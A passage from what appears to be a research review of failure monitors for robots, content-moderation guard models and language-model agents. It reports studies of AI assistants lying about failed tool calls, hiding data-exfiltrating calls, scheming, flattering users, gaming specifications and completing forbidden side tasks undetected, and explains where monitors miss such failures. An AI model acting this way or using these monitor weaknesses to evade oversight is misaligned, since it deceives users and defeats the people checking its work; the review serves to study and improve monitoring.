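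Accuracy depended heavily on what a viewer had to see to recognize a failure. Gemini scored 0.89 on videos of a Franka robot arm moving items between bins, where most failures were attempts that ran out of time. It scored 0.60 on videos of a Franka arm doing assembly, where success can depend on whether a part is fully seated. No other model scored higher on assembly in the main test.

At least one source may have made the models look worse than they were. FailBench uses videos from BotFails, a collection by Rolland and colleagues, and counts a run as failed if any frame has an anomaly label. But BotFails includes harmless anomalies, such as a person walking past. If those frames have the same label, a VLM that correctly called such a run a success would be marked wrong. BotFails is only one of the 13 sources in the average, so this would not change the overall result much.

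### Why fine-tuning did not help

Guardian, the best of the five fine-tuned failure detectors, scored 0.63, lower than every general-purpose VLM except the smallest. Navasardyan and colleagues also ran the detectors' base models with the same prompts and settings.

| Fine-tuned detector | Balanced accuracy | Its base model |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward | 0.619 | 0.675 |
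| ViFailback | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense | 0.503 | 0.506 |

All five did worse than their base models, although Guardian and FailSense were almost level. Guardian was that close only because of two sources from its own developers. Without them, it scored 0.596 and its base model 0.639. Similarly, fine-tuning improved Adejumo and colleagues' driving monitor on familiar scenarios but made it worse on new ones.

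An unbalanced test set can hide this problem. RoboFAC reports about 81% accuracy, but about 80% of its test cases were failures, so a detector that always answered "failure" would have scored nearly as well. FailBench includes 30 failures and 30 successes from RoboFAC's own videos, and the model labelled all of the failures and 28 of the successes as failures.

A general-purpose model may still be the wrong monitor if it is too similar to the policy. For example, π0.5 contains the VLM PaliGemma and FailSense is built on a newer version of it, so a robot and its monitor can easily share much of their training.

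### The benefit of the doubt

Navasardyan and colleagues read some of the written reasoning behind Gemma's mistakes and found that Gemma tended to treat unclear attempts as successes. In one case, a robot left a toy at the mouth of a drawer. Gemma's reasoning included the question of whether the toy was inside but no answer, and Gemma labelled the attempt a success. In another, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and Gemma's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl, which was empty. Gemma also labelled a grasp successful because some grapes appeared to be between the gripper's jaws in one camera view, although two other views showed them on the table.

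This was an informal reading of a small share of one model's errors, so it does not measure how common the bias is, but other results are consistent with the bias. Among 30 staged household failures, Gemini labelled 18 as successes and Gemma labelled eight. This is the more dangerous kind of mistake for a monitor, because nobody intervenes after a false "success".

Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for correct ones. Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that too little reasoning does not explain the errors. But difficult videos probably lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so the comparison does not show whether extra reasoning would help on a given video.

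A majority vote among models helped only slightly, scoring 0.78 compared with 0.76 for the best single model in that comparison, at about three times the cost. The three strongest models were all wrong on 134 attempts, or 6%. If their errors were unrelated, this would be roughly 2%, so some videos seem to be hard for all of them.

Showing the model less of the scene worked about as well. A gripper's jaws may fill only a few dozen pixels in a video of the whole workspace. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini look at four frames and draw a box around the area that would show whether the attempt had worked. They then cropped the video to that box and asked Gemini to judge the attempt.

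Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but introduced 160 new errors. The largest gain was on a set of simulated robots, from 0.69 to 0.80. On assembly, the score rose only from 0.57 to 0.59, so most of the difficulty remains even in a close-up. Gemma did slightly better on assembly with similar help, but its best score was only 0.65.

### Using a statistical detector to direct the VLM

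FIDeL, Rolland and colleagues' robot-arm monitor, also directs the VLM to part of the image, but chooses that part by comparing the scene with successful demonstrations. It divides each frame into patches and stores the average and spread of each patch's features at every moment of the task. During a run, it finds the stored moment that best matches the current frame, so working slowly doesn't by itself make a robot look abnormal.

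Optimal transport, the matching method, pairs the patches of the new frame with those of the stored one so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. An object that has shifted slightly can still pair closely with its old position, while a spilled cup has no good match. Each patch has its own threshold for each moment, which allows more variation where successful runs also vary. If enough patches exceed their thresholds, FIDeL uses the VLM to judge whether the difference is harmless.

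Rolland and colleagues first measured how well the statistical part detects anomalies of any kind. Its AUROC was 0.71 on BotFails and 0.87 on a soldering task that a learned policy carried out, compared with 0.65 and 0.83 for the better version of FAIL-Detect. STAC scored 0.54 on the soldering task, barely better than chance, possibly because an unexpected object on the table can change the image without making the policy's plans conflict.

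The VLM then filters out harmless anomalies. On BotFails, the full system was about 17 percentage points more accurate at detecting failures than earlier methods. But its false positive rate of 0.25 is far too high for a robot that stops at every alarm.

Sentinel's VLM can flag failures that STAC misses, which raises recall but also adds false alarms, whereas FIDeL's VLM can only cancel alarms. If FIDeL's VLM tends to judge ambiguous behavior as success, it is likely to cancel some correct alarms, which makes FIDeL's arrangement riskier when a missed failure is worse than an unnecessary stop.

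### Failures that leave little trace

Motion statistics are most useful for detecting jitter, collisions and abrupt changes of plan, which can cause damage within seconds and may look minor on video. They are least useful when the policy is consistently wrong. Seligmann and colleagues note that VLA-FAIL can miss failures in which a robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because neither its features nor its movements look unusual. Detecting these failures requires comparing the robot's actions with its instruction. VLMs seem fairly good at this when the evidence is clear. In the videos that Navasardyan and colleagues inspected, the models usually noticed when a robot had picked up the wrong object or one of the wrong colour.

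Loose grips and parts that stop just short of their sockets are harder for both approaches, because the policy's movements may be almost identical to those of a successful attempt and the visible difference may be tiny. Spills can be hard to detect for similar reasons. When a real arm poured coffee beans into a bowl, both versions of SAFE and the progress probe did worse than chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that beans can spill by accident even when the movements are normal, and that a few beans barely change the image. This explanation is tentative, because the test had only 20 runs per task and the probe scored well on the same task when it was trained without it.

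A robot can also fail by doing things in the wrong order, even when every individual image looks normal. If it has to press several buttons in sequence, FIDeL may match each press to a successful demonstration without detecting that the presses came in the wrong order. A VLM that receives the whole video has the information to catch this, but FIDeL's VLM receives only the current frame and a reference image.

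Touch or sound may be better evidence than video for failures of contact. Four of FailBench's sources include force or audio recordings, but none of the 13 detectors used them. A force sensor might register that a peg has not reached the bottom of its hole even when the failure is barely visible on camera, though FailBench did not test whether adding such data would improve the verdicts.

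## Moderating content of a kind not seen in training

Social platforms and chatbot companies have to detect harmful text and images, including kinds nobody anticipated. They use guard models, which label posts, prompts or a chatbot's responses as safe or unsafe. Designers can train a classifier on labelled examples or give a general model a written policy to apply without examples. A policy is much quicker to change than a training set, so the second approach should cope better with new harms. Clean tests of this are rare because commercial guard models are trained on vast safety datasets that may already cover any harm a tester picks.

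### From labelled examples to written policies

OpenAI offered the first kind of guard model to outside developers for free. Its *New and improved content moderation tooling* describes a set of GPT-based classifiers that assess whether text is sexual, hateful or violent, or promotes self-harm. To build such a classifier, people label thousands of examples according to a policy. The classifier never receives the policy and has to infer it from the differences between safe and unsafe examples. It runs quickly and takes little compute, but it has to be retrained whenever the policy changes.

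OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) set out the second approach. Experts write a policy and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 then labels the same examples using only the policy. Where the two sets of labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasons, clarify the wording and try again. They use the examples to test the policy, not to train the model. OpenAI said this cut a policy revision from months to hours. GPT-4 did better than minimally trained human moderators but worse than experienced ones, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI promotes GPT-4 as a way to reduce burden*.

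In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open models that take a policy and a piece of content, write out their reasoning and give a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents them as open versions of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements on policy-labelling tasks, so it learned to apply policies in general.

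The training helped in a test described in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), where each model judged content under several policies at once and scored a point only if every verdict was correct. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the model it was trained from and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. Even Safety Reasoner made at least one mistake on almost half of the items.

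OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is slow and expensive to run on all content. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, the company first runs small, fast classifiers and uses Safety Reasoner only on the content they flag. As in AESOP's two-stage design, the slower model can examine a new kind of harm only if the first stage flags it.

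Later guard models are designed to read policies with less compute. Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026) describes one with about 3 billion parameters, released in August 2026. The model reduces each policy to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence. To make the answer depend on the question, its developers had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that they broke one rule but not a closely related one, then trained the guard model on both questions. For instance, a text about a kidnapping should get a "no" when the question is about deliberate physical harm.

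*Shieldstral* (2026) tests this skill on 52 narrow categories that the developers designed separately from the training categories, and reports that the model reached an F1 score of 0.91. But one of the test categories was physical violence, which is hardly new to a model trained on 54 million examples, many from publicly available safety datasets.

### New policies and new harms

A policy can be new to a guard model even when the harms it covers are familiar. Most available comparisons test how models handle new policies.

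In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) came closest to a test on new harms. They set aside 20 content categories before writing any training policies for their guard model, also called AdaGuard, and used those categories to compare it with other guard models.

| Model | Source of its rules | F1 on the reserved categories |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | Fixed categories | 0.71 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Fixed categories | 0.74 |
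| WildGuard | Fixed categories | 0.78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | Written policy | 0.87 |
| AdaGuard | Written policy | 0.88 |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters, no guard training | Written policy | 0.89 |

The models that used the written policy did clearly better, and the best of them had no special training as a guard. However, the categories were new only to AdaGuard, and the other developers may also have used the public safety datasets that the test content came from. A guard model with fixed categories also loses points when its definition of a harm differs from the tester's, even if it recognises the harm. More reasoning did not always help. At its highest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-safeguard took 63 seconds per example instead of 8, and its score fell to 0.78.

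Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, used real posts from the social network Bluesky. Team members labelled 4,000 posts under Bluesky's policy, including 1,000 chosen at random. The table shows how several models did on the random posts.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 with Bluesky's policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
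| Llama 4 with Bluesky's policy | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Llama Guard 4 with Bluesky's policy | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Llama Guard 4 with its own categories | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Shieldstral with Bluesky's policy | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Bluesky's own moderation system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama 4, the general model that Majumdar and colleagues compared it with, even when both received the same policy. Shieldstral caught nearly all the harmful posts but flagged 34% of the sample, although fewer than 3% of the posts were harmful. This may be partly because Bluesky's policy is about 3,000 words long, whereas Shieldstral's training examples used one-sentence questions. These figures are rough because the random sample contained fewer than 30 harmful posts.

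Giving the models detailed rules and exceptions, rather than only category names, roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. But most of the harms were familiar, such as pornography, threats and rudeness. The Bluesky test therefore shows that general models can follow a policy they have not seen before, which is easier than recognising a new kind of harm.

Training a guard model on one policy can make it harder for the model to follow another. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports that image guards trained on an extreme policy did much worse under other policies. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), some existing guard models scored an F1 below 0.30 on 23 categories drawn from a gaming platform, including promotional scams and attempts to lure users to other sites.

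Other evidence favours labelled examples. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a small guard model that recognised unsafe prompts on four topics that had been left out of its training data. The omitted prompts came from the same dataset as the rest, though, so they probably resembled the training prompts in other ways. In *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a model trained on several hate-speech tasks generally did better on a task left out of its training than the same base model given only instructions.

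A written policy covers a new harm only if somebody foresaw it or wrote a description broad enough to include it. *SingGuard* (2026) states that its guard model may label a risk as safe if the current policy doesn't cover it. *ProGuard* (2025) tested whether models could notice such gaps. It removed half the categories from a policy, then asked models whether each piece of unsafe content belonged to a remaining category or to none. Most models struggled. Giving a model a written policy therefore helps most after someone has noticed a new harm and written it down.

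### Posts by people and responses by models

People whose posts are moderated by a guard model did not learn from the same training data, so they don't share its mistakes through training, though they can find and exploit its blind spots. A guard model that checks a chatbot may share the chatbot's mistakes. For example, an operator could use gpt-oss-safeguard to check gpt-oss, the model OpenAI made it from. If both had learned to treat a dangerous request as harmless, the chatbot would answer it and the guard would approve the answer. A high score on Bluesky posts is weak evidence that this risk is low.

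A guard can also learn another model's mistakes from the labels it is trained on. Shieldstral's developers discarded training examples when a language model disagreed with the original label. This removes many labelling errors, but it also removes cases that people labelled correctly and the language model got wrong.

### A benchmark with the failures left out

In May 2026, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, introduced a benchmark called MOOD that tests guard models on model behaviour they have not learned to label. To avoid the problem of unknown training data, they trained their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations that left out seven kinds of failure:

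- **Jailbreaks:** the user tricks the assistant into answering a harmful request, for example by putting it in code.
- **Missing tools:** the assistant lies about a function call, which is a request to an outside program. In one example, an attempt to create a playlist returns an error, and the assistant announces that the playlist is ready.
- **Hidden tool calls:** the assistant makes a call that nobody asked for and doesn't disclose it. While checking whether 17 is prime, one assistant emails the user's data to an outside address.
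- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes a program with a security hole.
- **Scheming:** the assistant's written reasoning contains a plan to harm the user without being caught.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user instead of giving a truthful answer.
- **Controlling behaviour:** the assistant subtly pushes the user towards harmful actions.

A language model then checked samples of the training data for these failures. It found apparent matches in fewer than 3% of the guard-training conversations for every kind except controlling behaviour (7.8%). Feng and colleagues attribute most of the matches to errors by the checking model. Still, the guard caught controlling behaviour more often than any other failure, so a little leakage may have helped.

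The guard model is a pretrained language model with an added layer that outputs the probability that a conversation is unsafe. Feng and colleagues combined it with two statistical detectors, perplexity and the Mahalanobis distance of the guard's own activations (its internal numbers). The combined score is

$$S_{\text{combined}}(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

where *S*<sub>OOD</sub> is high for unfamiliar conversations. They chose the largest weight λ that did not reduce recall on familiar harms, so they needed no examples of the new failures. For every monitor, they set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar, harmless conversations.

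The table shows recall for monitors built on Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. The last column is for an instruction-tuned model, one trained to follow instructions in general. It received a written constitution and scored how well each conversation complied with it.

| Kind of failure | Guard model | Guard and perplexity | Guard and Mahalanobis | Guard and both | Instruction-tuned model |
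|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harms | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% | 50.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% | 33.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% | 14.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% | 10.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% | 20.2% |
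| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% | 13.8% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% | 18.2% |
| Average of the seven new kinds | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% | 13.6% |

The published averages count familiar harms as an eighth test set, so they overstate how well the monitors caught new failures. On the seven new kinds of failure alone, the guard model caught 31.3%, about a third of its recall on familiar harms. Adding both detectors raised this by about eight percentage points, mostly by catching more jailbreaks and scheming. It barely improved detection of deceptive function calls or insecure code.

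Feng and colleagues also trained five guard models and used the highest of their scores. This did slightly worse than a single guard because the five models' scores were highly correlated. The models had learned from the same conversations, so they tended to miss the same failures.

### Why so many failures got through

The instruction-tuned model did badly partly because of the 1% limit. It occasionally gave very low compliance scores to harmless conversations, so the threshold had to be stricter, and many real failures no longer crossed it. If 2% of harmless conversations receive the worst possible score, flagging every conversation with that score would exceed the limit, so the monitor can flag nothing. Such ties would explain why the instruction-tuned versions of the other five models in the study scored 0.0% on every test, including familiar harms.

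Only one of the six models produced usable scores under this limit, so the 18.2% average comes from that model alone. Feng and colleagues did the instruction tuning themselves, on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The result is a poor guide to how gpt-oss-safeguard, or a large current model given the same constitution, would perform.

Perplexity has a different problem because it averages over the whole conversation. In a hypothetical 200-token conversation that would normally have a perplexity of 5, five very surprising tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, raise perplexity only to 5.7, while 60 mildly surprising tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 50, raise it to about 10. Extreme flattery is like the 60-token case because unusual words fill the whole response. A false report of success is closer to the five-token case, and its wording may not be surprising, since assistants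 say the same thing when a call works.

The results for Mahalanobis distance depend on where each conversation's activations lie in the guard model. Feng and colleagues plotted the activations for a 32-billion-parameter guard built on Qwen2.5. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Sycophantic and controlling responses fell near the same line, so the distance score added little. Function calls and insecure code lay further from it, and the detector produced its largest relative gains on them.

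Those relative gains are misleading. Recall on insecure code rose from zero to 3.2%, an infinite percentage increase, yet nearly all insecure code still went undetected. Recall on jailbreaks gained the most in percentage points, rising from 32.0% to 54.2%.

The line probably results from the guard's training. The guard was trained only to separate safe from unsafe conversations, so its training did little to preserve other differences. Dogs and cats overlapped in Li and colleagues' image classifier for the same reason.

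### The cost in false alarms

A detector that flags unfamiliar conversations will also flag harmless ones. To measure this, Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, a language absent from the guard model's training data. Alone, the model flagged none of them. With perplexity added, it flagged 10.9%, and with Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4%.

A false positive rate of 1% on familiar conversations therefore understates how often the Mahalanobis detector would flag harmless ones. If 1% of harmless traffic were as unfamiliar as the Swahili text, the overall false positive rate would nearly double, to about 2%. The designer could instead loosen the threshold of the guard model alone until it flagged 2% of harmless conversations. Its published average would then be 44.1%, almost the same as the 44.8% for the guard with Mahalanobis distance, so the detector would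 lose most of its advantage.

Adding only 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut its false positive rate on Swahili to 7.6% and left average recall at 44.8%. At that rate, the same 1% of unfamiliar traffic would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the overall false positive rate. But an operator first has to notice the new kind of harmless content and collect examples of it, and may have to do so again for the next language or writing style. The results on the seven failure sets also don't show whether the detector would now treat harmful Swahili conversations as familiar.

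### More data or a second detector?

Feng and colleagues compared adding the statistical detectors with using a larger guard model. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 guard with both detectors had a published average of 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% for a 32-billion-parameter guard without detectors. The gain from adding both detectors varied by model. For the largest Gemma guard, the average rose only from 40.4% to 40.8%, though Feng and colleagues suspect that they had not tuned that model's training well.

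Broadening the training data raised average recall more than adding both detectors did. In another experiment, they trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma guard on the original data plus six of the seven failures, then tested it on the seventh. Recall rose from 37.1% to 81.6% on scheming and from 2.8% to 40.7% on hidden tool calls. Averaged over the seven failures, recall was 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original guard with both detectors.

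Some of this improvement came from similarity between the test sets. Two of the seven involve deceptive function calls, so training on one helps with the other. To allow for this, Feng and colleagues also trained separate guards, each with one added failure type, and counted a case as caught if any of them flagged it. The guard trained on six failure types did much better than these separate guards on scheming and hidden tool calls, but about the same or worse on most of the others. Feng and colleagues conclude that varied data helps with some new failures but not reliably with the rest. Recall on insecure code remained very low, at 1.9%.

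Commercial guard models learn from far more varied data than the guards in MOOD, so they may generalise better than these results suggest. The seven failures were also not completely new to the underlying models, which had probably seen insecure code and flattery in pretraining. Feng and colleagues argue that a guard learns which behaviour counts as harmful mostly from later training, and the low recall supports this. A model can have seen plenty of insecure code without learning to flag it.

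### Why the driving tests came out the other way

In MOOD, a Mahalanobis detector helped catch jailbreaks and scheming that a language-model guard had missed. This result conflicts less than it first appears to with Elhafsi and colleagues' driving tests, in which a language model caught most of the stop signs on billboards that a Mahalanobis detector missed.

The driving monitor could draw on general knowledge of what billboards are for, whereas the MOOD guard had learned a narrow idea of harm from one set of labels. The anomalies also differed. Unlike a printed stop sign, a request written in code looks strange, so a statistical detector has something to measure.

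Deceptive function calls are closer to the example of the truckload of traffic lights, since ordinary parts form an unusual combination. An error message and a cheerful report of success are both ordinary, but reporting success despite the error is a lie. The statistical detectors mostly missed these cases, just as they often missed semantic anomalies on the road, and the guard model missed them too.

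A general model that reads the conversation seems the most likely to catch such a contradiction, but its test in MOOD was much harder than the driving monitor's. Elhafsi and colleagues' language model flagged 22% of harmless observations, while MOOD limited false alarms to 1%. Under that limit, the small instruction-tuned model caught 14.7% of hidden tool calls, the most of any monitor in the table, while the guard caught 2.8%. Even the best rate is far too low to rely on, but a larger model might do considerably better.

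## Language models that watch language-model agents

The guard models that Feng and colleagues tested missed nearly every conversation in which an assistant lied about a function call. Such a lie can do more damage when the assistant is an agent, a language model that carries out a task on its own with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's database. An agent may take hundreds of steps before a person looks at the result, so operators often use a second language model to review those steps.

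The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability depends partly on what the monitor can read.

### Actions, outputs and written reasoning

An agent's actions are its tool calls, which a monitor usually reads together with the results. Actions are the most direct record of what happened, but they often leave the agent's purpose unclear. For example, an agent that deletes log files may be tidying up or hiding a mistake. Outputs are the messages and finished work that the agent delivers. They are short and visible to any user, but a monitor that reads only outputs has to rely on the agent's own account of the job.

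Many models also write out a chain of thought before they act, which can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call monitoring this text a "new and fragile opportunity". They argue that a model often needs to write out intermediate steps to solve a hard problem, and a monitor can read those steps.

*Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post by OpenAI, describes monitoring a model's reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying its recall by its specificity, so one that flags everything scores 0. Longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. A small model that reasoned at length could also be easier to monitor than an equally capable larger model, but it needed more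 computing power.

How much a monitor benefits from reading an agent's reasoning depends on the agent. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), access to the reasoning greatly improved detection for GPT-5 but made much less difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which may explain part of the gap. Monitors also caught Claude very often without the reasoning, so there was less room to improve.

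Operators who use another company's model often cannot get the full text of its reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's models gave outside developers only summaries in May 2026, and several of Anthropic's models omitted the reasoning by default. Companies have a safety argument for keeping reasoning private. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers not to train reasoning to "look nice", because the text could then stop matching what the model does. For the same reason, its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) stops short of recommending that companies publish the reasoning.

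Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from problems that take about six minutes for earlier models, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI also found in its own tests that Astra's reasoning was less revealing than that of earlier models, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

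### Why choose a weaker monitor?

Even if an agent reasons candidly, monitoring its reasoning gives no protection when the monitor misses what is there. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for this kind of monitoring to work, and a weak monitor is enough to break one of them. This is a reason to use the most capable model available as the monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier agent to monitor another as typical.

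But developers who suspect that an agent may work against them have much the same reason to suspect a second model of similar ability and training. The second model might let a harmful action through on purpose, or it might be lenient toward actions like its own. In trusted monitoring, a weaker model that developers think is safe reviews the actions of a stronger one that may not be. Developers trust the weaker model largely because a model that is bad at planning and concealment is unlikely to deceive them for long without a visible slip. The weaker model also costs less to run on every action.

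The drawback of using a weaker model as a monitor is that it understands less of what it reviews. METR found that more capable models were better both at monitoring and at secretly completing forbidden side tasks. It also found that when monitors could not read an agent's reasoning, the gap in ability between monitor and agent seemed to predict how often the agent completed a side task undetected.

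Researchers hope to reduce this disadvantage. AISI's Alignment Project lists work on tests of whether a model can be trusted, and on monitors trained for narrow skills such as finding security holes. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weak monitor did better with more computing time for reasoning. None of these approaches helps if an honest but weak monitor shares the agent's blind spots.

### Misses and false alarms across 22 models

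Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 12 commercial and 10 open language models as monitors. The benchmark has 3,010 samples, arranged in pairs. Each pair contains a bad response and an acceptable response to the same task, so a monitor can't succeed by reacting to the topic alone. The bad responses are of three kinds:

- **Safety and permission violations:** the model gives a harmful answer or writes code with a security hole.
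- **Sycophancy and bias:** the model gives the wrong answer after a hint such as "I am certain that the answer is D". The researchers kept only cases in which the same model had answered correctly without the hint.
- **Specification gaming:** the model appears to succeed by exploiting a loophole. In one set-up, the prompt mentions that the system will trust the model's own report on whether its tests passed.

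Miss rates ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.7, and open models generally missed more than commercial ones. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had some of the lower miss rates. The open model gpt-oss-120b and the commercial model Grok 4 Fast rarely flagged acceptable responses, while two versions of Llama 3.1 flagged them often. Across all 22 models, the correlation between miss rate and false positive rate was −0.54, so some of the difference between models comes from how readily each one flags responses.

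The table shows four monitors under two prompts. The direct prompt required only a verdict, while the evidence prompt also required the monitor to quote the passage that justified an alarm.

| Monitor | Miss rate, direct | False positive rate, direct | Miss rate, evidence | False positive rate, evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
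| Qwen3-14B | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

With the evidence prompt, all four monitors missed fewer bad responses, but three raised many more false alarms and only Qwen raised fewer. Balanced accuracy with the direct prompt was between about 0.65 and 0.75. If one response in 100 were bad, only about one in 43 of Gemini's alarms under that prompt would be real.

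Sycophancy was the hardest to detect for three of the four monitors. DeepSeek-V3, for example, missed 33% of those cases but only 1% of the safety violations. This may be partly because the questions were difficult, with some taken from mathematics competitions and graduate-level science. A monitor that can solve the problem can recognize a wrong answer, whereas a weaker one may have only the hint as evidence.

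For specification gaming, the problem was false alarms, which occurred at rates of 0.47 to 0.65 with the direct prompt. The tasks contained invitations to cheat, so the monitors may have been reacting to the invitation even when the response contained no cheating. Real tasks seldom contain such open invitations, so the false-alarm rate might be lower there.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning on easily collected examples would help a monitor recognise subtler ones. After they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on insecure code, its miss rate on similar code fell from 0.15 to almost zero, but its miss rate on specification gaming in coding tasks rose from 0.43 to 0.90.

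The false positive rate on the same tasks also fell, from 0.47 to 0.01, and balanced accuracy was about 0.55 both before and after training, so the model lost little skill. It could barely tell gaming from honest work even before training, and training mainly made it stop raising alarms.

### Agents that wrongly report success

An airline's AI agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of either. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this a false success. He studied 9,876 runs by eight models on tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service test in which a program checks the final state of the system. The agents failed 1,730 times, and in 616 of those runs the closing message claimed success.

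False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. Qwen tended to reason about why an action should have worked without checking whether it had. A monitor that read this reasoning would have found the same mistaken claim of success in more detail.

Advani asked five language models to judge whether the agent had completed its task. He tried five prompts, including one with a checklist and one that left out the closing message. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC of 0.64. Giving the models the exact requirements of the task did not help, and the best score was then 0.63.

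Confident closing messages misled the judges. Advani compared how three judges scored false successes and honest failures, in which the agent admitted that it could not finish. Both are failures, but the judges scored the honest ones 0.27 to 0.36 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score meant the agent was more likely to have failed. In a small follow-up test, rewriting honest admissions in a confident style changed about 20–25% of verdicts.

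A much simpler detector scored 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. It counts words and pairs of words, gives more weight to those that are rare across runs, and feeds the results to a classifier trained on labelled runs. A simpler version of the classifier scored 0.85.

Advani also used wording to label the false successes, searching closing messages for phrases such as "has been processed", so the detector might only have learned to recognise his search terms. But hiding the 30 most telling terms barely affected its score. In an easier version of the test, hiding the whole closing message lowered the score only from 0.93 to 0.92, so the rest of the conversation also contains useful clues.

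The labelled examples explain much of the detector's advantage. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, it scored between 0.67 and 0.70, only slightly above the best judge. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new domain, the score rose to between 0.79 and 0.83. The judges had no labelled examples. They were also models from 2024 and 2025, and a stronger judge might do better.

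Another comparison in the paper exaggerates the gap. When each method flags 10% of runs, the paper reports that the word detector catches 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. But the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's runs and about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can catch only 22% of false successes. AUROC does not depend on the share of false successes, so the comparison of 0.83 with 0.64 is fairer.

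Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, a test in which coding agents use simulated personal apps. All the runs were failures, and the task was to separate false claims of success from honest reports of failure. A detector that counted calls to the apps scored 0.95, while the best judge scored 0.54. But a judge that correctly rated every run as a failure would have had no basis for ranking them, so 0.54 is not good evidence that the judges were wrong.

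False successes made up only 3% of failures in tau2-bench's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Other differences between that domain and the rest may also have contributed to the low rate. A judge given only a transcript cannot make this kind of check, such as looking up whether a refund exists.

### Cheap monitors and exact checks

Some methods can sometimes check an agent's claims without a second language model. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested two that need less computation. One is a statistical detector trained only on healthy runs, a form of nominal data. It uses telemetry, meaning measurements of each step: a numerical summary of the text, the agent's uncertainty about its tokens, and details such as which tool it called.

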